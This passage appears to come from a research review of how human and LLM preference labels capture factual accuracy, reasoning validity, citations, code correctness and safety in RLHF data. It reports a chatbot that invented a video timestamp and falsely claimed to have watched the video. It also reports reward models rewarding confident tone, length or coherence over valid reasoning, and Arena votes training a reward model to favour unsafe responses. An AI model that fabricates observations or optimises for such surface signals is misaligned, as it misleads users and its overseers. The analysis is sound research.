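The crowd and the researchers ranked the three tones by factual errors in opposite orders. The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd marked.

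Individual workers probably noticed more errors than these figures show. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four workers' marks for each response by majority, so an error that only one of them noticed was not counted. If the second experiment used the same method, and each worker independently noticed 30% of the errors and raised no false alarms, the combined marks would include about 22% of the errors, counting a tied vote as half. A true error rate of 20.3% would then appear as 4.4%, close to the 4.3% in the table. By the same calculation, each worker noticed about 18% of the errors in the assertive responses. On these assumptions, the assertive tone made workers miss about two-fifths of the errors they would otherwise have noticed.

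The researchers' figures come from small samples. If they spread the 300 examples evenly over the five styles, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses. But the gap between the crowd and the researchers is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Workers could find the inconsistencies by comparing the response with the prompt on the same screen, yet in the uninstructed responses they marked only about a third as many as the researchers did. Lack of time may be part of the reason. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair, a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for several kinds of error. Jain and colleagues' workers spent almost as long on a single sentence.

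More assertive responses also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone may raise ratings, or people may perceive good answers as more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness faster than quality, but the models differed in many other ways.

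### Accuracy in Arena votes

Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 Arena votes on English-language prompts, cast in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, scored every response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style and helpfulness. A score of 10 means every checkable claim is correct, 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and 0 or 1 means the response is fundamentally wrong or made up.

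When the two responses had different scores, the one with the higher score won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. But more accurate responses may also be longer, better written or the work of a more popular model. To separate these effects, Fradkin and colleagues fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model in which the value of a response to a voter is

V = S + M − βL(s)

S is a weighted sum of 13 style features, such as length and tables, and M is a constant for the language model that wrote the response. L(s) is the value a response loses by scoring s instead of 10 for accuracy, and β, which averages 1, is how much the voter cares about accuracy. The full model also includes terms for the response's position on the screen and for how the prompt changes people's preferences. Voters who don't reject both responses pick A over B with probability σ(V_A − V_B). The last column of the table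 is calculated from the losses for two responses that differ only in accuracy.

| Accuracy score s | Loss L(s) | How often a response scored 10 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 5.2 | 99% |

Differences in factual accuracy affect votes most at the bottom of the scale. A response scored 7 for accuracy beats one scored 3 in 73% of votes, but a perfect response beats one scored 7 in only 57%. Few responses score 0, so the figure for that score is imprecise.

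Length can outweigh a small error. A response that is one standard deviation longer (here, roughly three times as long) wins 60% of the time, or 0.39 in log-odds. If the response scored 7 has this advantage, the perfect one's log-odds of winning are 0.29 − 0.39 = −0.10, so it wins about 48% of the time. A response scored 3 would need to be more than three standard deviations longer to win half the time against a perfect one.

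Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Another version of their model, which sorts users into three groups, predicts the votes somewhat better. In that version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. This last group accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy.

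These percentages describe votes better than they describe people, because the model treats every vote as if it came from a different person. Someone who checks one answer and skims another therefore looks like two kinds of user. The model also can't distinguish people who don't care about an error from people who don't notice it, because both groups vote on style, as in the detection model.

The 16% also depends on the assumption that lower accuracy can never make a response more attractive. The model requires the loss to grow as the score falls, and it doesn't allow β to be negative. A version that allowed negative values of β fitted the votes equally well, but it estimated that 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers. It seems unlikely that many people want errors. These users may dislike something that tends to accompany accurate answers, or the judge may have scored some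 answers wrongly.

The judge's scores are least reliable in the middle of the scale. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the same responses, and grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). The two models' scores fell in the same group for 81% of responses. Claude's scores matched 91% of the first judge's high scores by group, but only 46% of its middle ones. Random scoring mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so moderate factual errors may lose more votes than the table shows.

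Each judge saw only the prompt and the response, so a false claim that neither judge recognised would count as accurate. The accuracy score also includes whether code would run and whether creative writing followed the instructions. Users can notice some of these failures without checking any facts, which may explain part of accuracy's large effect.

### How both results can hold

The two studies mostly cover errors of different severity. Hosking and colleagues' yes-or-no mark counts one wrong detail in a summary the same as an entirely wrong answer. News summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides seldom depend on a single fact, so most of their factual errors were probably minor, and GLM 5.2 would have scored them between 6 and 9. Fradkin and colleagues also found small effects in that range. The large effect in their data comes from badly wrong answers, which were probably rare in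 Hosking and colleagues' study.

Arena's users write their own prompts, so they know what they need and can sometimes try the answer out, whereas Hosking and colleagues' raters judged product descriptions they would never use. A rater with no use for a response has little reason to check it and can easily give a 4 to a description that is fluent but false.

A third study used some of the same votes as Fradkin and colleagues and ranked accuracy lower. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 Arena conversations from the 2024 data. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose which response had more of a trait, such as factual correctness, or declared that neither or both did. The researchers compared these choices with the users' votes and calculated

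strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favours one response. Kappa (κ) measures how much the trait and the vote agree beyond chance in those pairs.

| A response that... | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| provides more examples | 0.10 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
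| acknowledges its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

A strength of 0.11 could mean that factual correctness differs in half of all pairs and the more correct response wins 61% of those pairs, or that it differs in only a fifth of pairs and the more correct response wins about 78% of them. Fradkin and colleagues measured how much a given difference in accuracy affects a vote, but strength also depends on how often such differences occur. Serious differences are fairly rare on Arena, where the judge gave 56% of responses a 9 or a 10.

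Strength also isn't adjusted for other traits, so a vote for a longer, more correct response counts towards the strength of both length and correctness. Strength is still a useful guide to what a reward model can learn from a dataset. One trained on these votes has more evidence about formatting than about accuracy, even if a serious error lowers a response's chance of winning far more than poor formatting does.

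### Citations as a test case

Voters are unusually able to check facts when a response cites sources, because they can open a source and see whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes in a section of Arena for models that search the web. The responses contained clickable links, and users tended to prefer responses that cited more sources.

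Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the content of cited sources affected votes. They had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

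These are correlations, and responses with more irrelevant citations may also cover more ground, which users might like for its own sake. The "irrelevant" category also includes some sources on related topics, and claims that go slightly beyond the cited page. Even so, if many users had opened the links and voted accordingly, supporting citations should have helped much more than irrelevant ones.

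Researchers voting on answers to scientific questions showed a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied two sets of votes by people who had access to the cited papers. The larger set has 12,249 choices from SciArena, a site where researchers compare two models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. The smaller set, ResearchQA, has 169 choices by annotators with PhD-level training. For each response, Hou and colleagues counted the citations and measured their diversity:

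diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

where each p is the share of the citations that go to one source. Eight citations of a single paper have a diversity of 0, and one citation each of eight papers has a diversity of 3.

The next table shows how a response's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other response on one measure grows by one standard deviation. Each estimate controls for the other measures and for how much of the response's content is unique.

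| Measure | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The ResearchQA annotators penalised mismatched references, meaning citations with no entry in the reference list or entries that the text never cites. But they also strongly preferred longer answers.

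The researchers' preferences may be closer to those of Search Arena's users than they first appear. Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources that a response cited, while Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations separately from their variety. Citing a new paper usually raises both the number, which the researchers disliked, and the variety, which they liked. Citing the same paper again raises the number and often lowers the variety, so it counts against a response on both measures. The users and the researchers could therefore both like a wide range of sources, with the researchers also disliking repeated citations of the same few.

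Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the cited papers supported the claims. A reader can spot a mismatched reference without opening any paper, so the penalty for mismatches doesn't show that the researchers checked the evidence. They might have rewarded irrelevant citations as much as Search Arena's users did. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take shortcuts when judging citations.

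Both groups had access to the sources, so access alone can't explain the remaining difference. Hosking and colleagues' inconsistency results also show that people miss errors even with the evidence on the screen. Access might still help more when a researcher already knows some of the papers and can judge a citation from its title.

Experts seem slightly less drawn than non-experts to easily seen traits such as verbosity and structured formatting. The best evidence is MultiPref, a dataset in which both groups judged the same pairs of responses. Findeis and colleagues split each group's votes into two sets. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for experts, compared with 0.37 in both sets for non-experts. The strength of structured formatting was 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts.

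The task may matter at least as much. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both models receive the same retrieved passages and are asked for plain text without bullet points or bold type, so neither response can win by finding better papers or having a more attractive layout. Someone who asks for the current state of a research field also wants to know which papers to read, so the choice of citations is part of the answer. In Search Arena, by contrast, each system ran its own searches, and the prompts ranged from shopping advice to creative writing.

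These studies can't separate the effects of expertise and task, because the two groups voted on different responses to different questions. A direct test would show the same pairs to experts and non-experts and give half of each group the relevant source passages.

### Which factual errors votes register

The most controlled evidence on errors in long answers comes from Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators compared each pair. They declared a tie in 18% of cases and preferred the answer without the inserted errors in 77% of the rest.

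Overall, annotators chose the sounder answer in 63% of all judgements and the one with the errors in 19%. If those who missed the errors but still picked a side were equally likely to pick either answer, another 19% of judgements favoured the sounder answer by luck, and only about 44% reflect an error that someone noticed. The two answers also differed in wording, which may have affected some choices. Errors that a model makes on its own could also be harder to spot than inserted ones.

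Comparing two responses can reveal an error when they disagree. A user who asks when the Suez Canal opened and sees 1869 in one response and 1896 in the other knows that at least one is wrong and can look up the date. If the responses are long histories of the canal, one may make a false claim about something the other doesn't mention, so no disagreement prompts the user to check. This would help explain the difference between short and long answers, but none of these studies tested it.

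Votes seem to reflect some differences in factual content even without citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. In 544 votes between the two versions, users showed no significant overall preference, but they significantly preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact. These users may have been rewarding correct answers, since web search greatly improves the accuracy of Gemini models on short factual questions. They may also have been rewarding precision, since the researchers noticed that search-based responses typically gave more exact dates and figures.

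Votes most reliably reflect errors that make an answer useless to the person who asked. One Arena user gave a chatbot a link to a video of a baseball game and asked when the player with the number 4 on his shirt came up to bat. The chatbot made up a time and claimed to have watched the video. GLM 5.2 scored this response 0. A user could play the video and find that the time was wrong. Users can also tell when a program doesn't run, provided they try it.

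Voters often miss a false detail in a long and otherwise sound answer, especially if the tone is confident, and their votes barely distinguish a citation that supports a claim from one that doesn't. If a user asks only what year a canal opened, a wrong year makes the whole answer wrong. In a history of several hundred words, the same mistake might lower the accuracy score only to 7, and the response's greater length could easily make up for that. Developers who want to train a model to avoid such errors need a signal that applies to individual claims, such as a reward for each claim that passes a fact-check.

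## Logical validity

Reasoning is valid when each step follows from what came before. Valid reasoning usually goes together with a correct final answer, but a response can reach a correct answer by invalid reasoning, or a wrong answer by reasoning that is valid except for one step. For example, two responses might simplify the fraction 16/64. One strikes out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and writes 1/4, which is correct. The other halves the top and bottom repeatedly, getting 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8, then makes a mistake on the last halving and writes 1/3. Halving is a sound method even though the second response got the wrong answer. Striking out digits is not, because it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

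An annotator who picks one of these responses rewards either a bad method or a wrong number, and the label doesn't record which quality decided the choice. Suppose a correct answer adds a points to a response's score and valid reasoning adds b. If 60% of annotators pick the response that ends in 1/4, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a − b = 0.41. This difference is consistent with annotators who ignore reasoning (a = 0.41, b = 0) and with annotators who care a lot about both the answer and the reasoning (a = 2.41, b = 2).

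To separate the two, a dataset also needs other kinds of pairs. If annotators choose a response that is correct and valid over one that is neither 80% of the time, then a + b = 1.39, which makes a about 0.90 and b about 0.49. These numbers are invented, but separating a from b is a real difficulty when correct answers and valid steps nearly always occur together. The labels then determine only the sum, and a reward model can fit them by checking the answer and ignoring the steps.

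### Noticing a flaw behind a correct answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders catch invalid reasoning that leads to a correct answer. They spoiled the reasoning in good solutions to mathematics problems by removing a necessary fact from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a language model write a circular argument that merely asserts the answer. Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3, and a flawed solution counted as caught if it scored below 3.

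The human graders, 195 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, graded school-level problems. Nine reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, graded a larger set that included harder problems.

| Solution | People graded correctly | Reasoning models graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, correct answer | 83.1% | 90.5–96.6% |
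| Invalid reasoning, correct answer | 74.5% | 25.2–83.4% |
| Invalid reasoning, wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4–99.9% |

People did somewhat worse when the answer was correct, and they were close to chance at noticing a deleted step. If someone graded a valid and an invalid solution independently at these rates, and picked at random when both got the same verdict, they would choose the valid one about 79% of the time. Ordinary annotators would probably do worse, because these graders had a rubric that told them to judge the reasoning, with examples of correct answers that deserved low marks.

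The reasoning models caught nearly all the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but far fewer of those with correct answers. Of the latter, OpenAI's o1 caught a quarter, GPT-5 about half, and Claude Fable 5 the most, at 83.4%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular argument about a collection of toy cars and trucks, crediting the student with an equation the student had never written.

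Sun and colleagues tested whether correct final answers were misleading the models. They took flawed solutions that four openly released models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer, making it wrong. The models then correctly rejected between 50% and 87% of the solutions, which had already been flawed before the change. LLM judges supply much of today's preference data, so their labels may also reward a correct answer regardless of how the response reached it.

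Whether some of these flaws count as failures depends on convention. A reader who can fill in a missing step may reasonably consider the solution complete, and the models were least accurate on solutions with a deleted step. Circular arguments are clearer failures of logic, and most of the models detected most of them.

### What changes a reward model's score

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied which features of a mathematical solution affect reward models' scores. They tested four models, all trained to predict correctness rather than human preferences. One is an outcome reward model built on Llama 3.1. The other three are process reward models, which score individual steps. One of them is also built on Llama 3.1, and two are from the Skywork-o1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

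The problems came from five test sets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, GaoKao-2023-En, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench (competition problems). Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem, then removed part of the reward model's input: the problem statement, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In other tests, they randomly changed the numbers in the problem or paired the solution with a different problem. They recorded how much each change moved the score.

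Removing the problem statement changed the smaller Skywork model's scores the least, while removing all the steps changed them far more. Giving the model a different problem had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had a large one, especially on GSM8K.

The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-n selection. The Skywork model selected from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama reward models selected from 8 by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four of the test sets.

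| What the reward model saw | Skywork process model (1.5B) | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Full solution, no problem | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Problem, second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Problem, first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong problem, full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

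Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly score solutions on coherence, not on whether the reasoning solves the problem. The Skywork results fit this conclusion better than the Llama results do. Removing the problem statement cut the benefit of selection with the Llama outcome model by 29%, about as much as removing half of the solution did.

The problem statement may matter so little simply because a worked solution usually repeats its numbers and says what they stand for, so a reward model can often reconstruct the question. Even a perfect validity checker could judge most steps without seeing the problem, because it would only need to check whether each step followed from what the solution had already stated.

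A perfect checker would also lower its score when the numbers changed or the solution belonged to a different problem, because the solution would then be wrong. It would also change its score when half of the argument was missing. We would therefore expect the pattern that Xu and colleagues found whether a model checks coherence or validity. Telling these apart requires solutions that read well and reach the correct answer through an invalid step, like those Sun and colleagues wrote.

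None of the four models was trained on human preferences, so these results don't directly measure what a reward model learns from such preferences. They do show that training on correctness labels doesn't guarantee that a reward model checks the reasoning, even though those labels address mathematics more directly than a general preference does.

### Labels for single steps

A step-level label records whether a particular step is correct. A process reward model trained on such labels estimates

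P(the first k steps are correct | the problem)

for each k. In the fraction example, an annotator would mark striking out the digits as wrong, the first three halvings as correct and the last one as wrong. The sound method then gets credit despite its wrong answer, and the bad method gets none for its correct one. A choice between the two whole responses can't do both.

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. A language model continues the solution from a given step many times, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the correct final answer. If 8 of 10 continuations from 2/8 end in 1/4, that step scores 0.8. But striking out the sixes already produces 1/4, so every continuation from that step may end correctly, which would give the worst step in either response a perfect score.

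Sun and colleagues used their flawed solutions to test process reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the solutions with a wrong final answer but 67.8% of those with a correct one. It caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the solutions with a deleted step. They suspect that automatic labels are part of the cause, because a strong language model can recover from a gap or a jumbled order and still reach the correct answer. They also suggest that the reward models may judge each step too much in isolation. They didn't test either explanation by training a model on different labels.

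In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama process model was slightly worse than the outcome model at selecting solutions with correct answers (33.0% against 35.2%). The test counted only final answers and would penalize a process model for preferring sound reasoning with a slip at the end, so the result doesn't show that step labels are useless. But a developer who cares only about final answers may gain nothing from step labels, and one who cares about the reasoning has to measure it separately.

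### The right choice for the wrong reason

A judge can also pick the better response without noticing what makes it better. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in generative reward models and LLM judges, which write out their reasons before choosing.

They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into specific points, such as "this response exceeds the character limit", and dropped vague praise. Each comparison had between three and seven points. The model under test then listed five reasons and made its choice, and another language model matched those reasons to the human points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. No reason could match more than one point. The resulting measure is

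rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human points)

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, all preferred the same response. The experts objected that the losing response exceeded 100 characters and never named the game, and o3 identified both faults. The smaller model, o3-mini, instead cited the winning response's emojis and its heading, which labelled it as under 100 characters. Of the experts' four points, o3 matched three and o3-mini matched none.

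The two models chose the human-preferred response about equally often across the benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4.

A model can score 0.4 without 60% of its reasons being wrong, because it gets no credit for a real flaw that the experts missed. The experts' explanations also may not be what decided their choices, since Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made. The same may be true of a model's reasons. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than either score, because both models were scored against the same list of human points.

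The effect of training is more informative still. When Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model only to predict the human choice, its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers then trained the model with a different reward:

reward = match with the human reasons × correctness of the choice

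The choice counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and a correct choice with no matching reason earns nothing. Rationale consistency rose to 37%. Accuracy on the code questions in RM-Bench rose from 81.3% with choice-only training to 84.4%, and a smaller model improved from 77.8% to 82.2%. The reasons evidently contained useful information about code that the models had not learned from the choices alone.

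An ordinary reward model that outputs only a score learns from the same kind of signal as the choice-only model. It could well learn similar shortcuts, but it writes no reasons that would reveal them.

### Grading proofs

Graders of a proof have to judge its reasoning and can't simply check a final number, and even experts often disagree about the reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote research-level problems and graded language models' solutions to them. When several mathematicians graded the same solution on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave it the same score only 56.2% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. Their agreement on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the solution contained faulty logic or reached correct conclusions, ranged from 66.7% to 93.7%, depending on the question.

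The regrading covered only a small sample, but the errors the mathematicians found may help explain the disagreement. A typical flawed proof contained a single unjustified assumption, often presented confidently as a well-known result. Different models sometimes made the same assumption, so an annotator comparing their responses would see no difference that could alert them to the error.

Final answers were only a moderate guide to the quality of a proof. Many of the problems had follow-up questions with checkable answers. Schmitt and colleagues found that scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.51 with the mathematicians' grades for the main solution. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions but completely solved an estimated 49% of the main problems.

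Graders can also agree about an error but disagree about how much it matters. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares grades for student proofs. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, and their disagreements often arose because one of them had missed an error. A language model's grades matched theirs on only 63% to 67% of solutions. The model often found the errors but graded them more harshly, and it required steps that the course allowed students to skip. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in university-level proofs, where language models identified a fatal error and still gave generous partial credit.

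A grader's strictness matters less in a pairwise comparison than in a grade. A harsh grader and a lenient one can put two proofs in the same order if each applies the same standard to both. Missing an error is more serious than being too harsh or lenient, because it can reverse the order.

Polished writing makes errors easier to miss. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares a language model's grades with and without supporting material such as a reference solution. Of the 20 proofs whose grades differed most, 16 looked sophisticated but contained fundamental logical errors. The model gave one of them the full 7 points without the material and 1 point with it, after finding that a key inequality didn't hold in general.

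The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could abstain if a proof was outside their expertise. After several hundred proofs, they were also given a language model's summary of each proof's issues, without a verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. They didn't agree with the model's own verdicts significantly more or less often after getting the summaries, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to it.

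### Grading code

A program can look logical and still fail when it runs, so tests can reveal errors that readers missed. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, collected 660 pairs of short Python programs. Each pair contained a correct program written by a person and a model-written program that had failed a test. Three software developers judged each pair for correctness, spending an average of 6.8 minutes each, and their majority vote picked the correct program 84.9% of the time.

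So in about 100 pairs, the tests had exposed an error that didn't decide the developers' vote. If the developers' mistakes were independent, each of them would have been right about 75% of the time, which is closer to what a dataset with one label per pair would record. They reported high or very high confidence throughout, so their confidence gave no warning of these mistakes. The majority did worse at choosing the more efficient or more secure program, failing on up to 40.3% of those pairs by Liu and colleagues' count.

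These developers were told to judge correctness. People who simply choose the answer they prefer may give correctness less weight, even when they doubt that an answer is correct. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from Stack Overflow. Their preferences correlated only 0.26 with their own ratings of whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, and depended more on how readable and informative the answers were. If they rated most of the answers as correct, though, correctness could have affected few of their choices.

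Voters on the site that Zhuo and colleagues built can run the code, but their labels still don't show where a program went wrong. In one example, both models' programs for a picture gallery looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a proper grid of images when it ran. A voter could vote against the other program without knowing which line was at fault.

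## Safety

An annotator can easily see that a response insults the reader or refuses a request. Judging whether technical instructions would help someone do damage is much harder, and may take an engineer or a chemist. People who fully understand a response can also disagree about whether a chatbot should have given it.

Reward models can do well on the easier part of safety. The two Skywork models tested on RewardBench 2 scored 94.0% and 96.7% on safety, though they learned partly from AI labels. Revel and colleagues found that training on human labels alone made a reward model favour harmless responses, which it had previously penalised. But human labels can also have the opposite effect, depending on who the labellers are and what they are asked to judge.

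### Votes for and against refusals

Movva and colleagues, whose method identifies the traits that predict people's choices, found that datasets conflict on how to handle harmful requests. The table shows how much a response's predicted win rate changes when it has a trait, after adjusting for length.

| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
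| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 |

HH-RLHF's annotators generally disliked evasive answers but preferred deflection when the request was unethical. In the study's Arena results, users voted against refusals more strongly than against any other trait. The Tulu 3 data also shows a preference for compliance, and most of its labels came from GPT-4o, so the preference isn't limited to human voters.

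Other evidence supports the Arena result. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%.

The Arena requests behind this effect were not necessarily dangerous. Movva and colleagues give four examples in which the refusal lost, all of them requests for fiction, mostly sexual or deliberately disgusting. In one, the user wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other survivors. A company might not want its chatbot to write this story, but the story wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

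### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Arena preference votes. It scored 8.9% on safety in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

A reward model that had learned nothing about safety should have scored close to 25%. The Arena votes had therefore led the model trained on them to favor less safe responses. Length may explain part of this, since refusals tend to be short and Arena's users like longer responses.

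The researchers then ranked pairs by how strongly they contrasted a refusal with an unsafe response, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the top 1,000, and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

A small share of the labels caused much of the harm to safety. The two Arena releases that Movva and colleagues used contain roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering. The fix only partly worked, since 46.2% is about half of what the Skywork models score. The refusal trait appeared in 16% of pairs, so many votes against refusals probably remained in the data.

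The same swaps also changed the chatbot ranking based on Arena votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 66% of contests. Sixteen of the 30 ranked models moved by at least 50 points.

### Judging as a user or as an annotator

Arena's users vote on answers to their own requests. HH-RLHF's annotators were paid and, for some comparisons, were told to judge harmlessness. The two datasets therefore differ in both who judged the responses and what they were asked to judge, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

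An experiment with paid participants acting as users suggests that the question matters a great deal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people through Prolific and gave them requests with a stated motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either to compile a light-hearted book or to find ones that could be used against certain groups. Participants then rated a response on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

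Across 3,840 ratings, participants preferred full compliance even when the motive was malicious. These crowd workers had no harmful requests of their own, yet they reacted to refusals much as Arena's users do. However, the researchers assigned the motives and chose requests that were ambiguous without them, so participants might have reacted differently to a clearly dangerous request, such as one for help making a nerve agent.

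Zheng and colleagues also tested partial compliance, where the response gives general information but omits actionable details without openly refusing. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Six reward models undervalued such responses, and nine chatbots rarely produced them. A dataset that compares only refusals with full compliance cannot show that people would accept partial compliance, however many votes it contains.

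People's behaviour after a refusal gives a similar signal to their votes. Kireyev used chat logs to compare cases where a model refused a request with cases where the same model granted a nearly identical one, a difference that can arise from random sampling, and measured whether the user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, users were significantly less likely to continue after a refusal, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4.

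A developer who treated continued use as a sign of quality would often reward compliance. But when a user leaves after the model refuses to help with a crime, the safety policy may have worked.

### Where people draw the line

Annotators asked to judge harm directly may still disagree about what is harmful. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the harmless end of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the harmful end. The researchers told participants to use their own values and judgement for anything in between.

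A language model had written the requests at 11 intended levels of harm, and Li and colleagues selected more from the middle levels. The ratings rose with the intended level (a correlation of 0.59), so people broadly agreed on which requests were more harmful. They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Requests involving direct dangers, such as harm to children or crime, tended to get higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm.

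Participants with more experience of toxic content online gave higher ratings, and more educated participants gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Recruiting a more balanced group of annotators would therefore not remove most of the disagreement.

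Part of the variation comes from people contradicting themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in PluriHarms and PRISM. They took three pairs of requests from PluriHarms that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

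One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron control systems while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the participant was reacting to the wording. They add that people without technical expertise may be unable to judge requests about reactors or hacking.

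Annotators who lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous response could reverse a preference label. Suppose one response describes reactor safety in general terms and another gives working instructions for disabling it. If a hypothetical 20% of annotators recognise the danger and choose the general response, and 30% of the others choose it for its style, the general response wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit then scores the dangerous response 0.24 points higher. Refusals rarely pose this problem because annotators don't need expertise to recognise them.

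### How many harm labels flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The flips come from PluriHarms alone, where people rated single requests instead of choosing between responses. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

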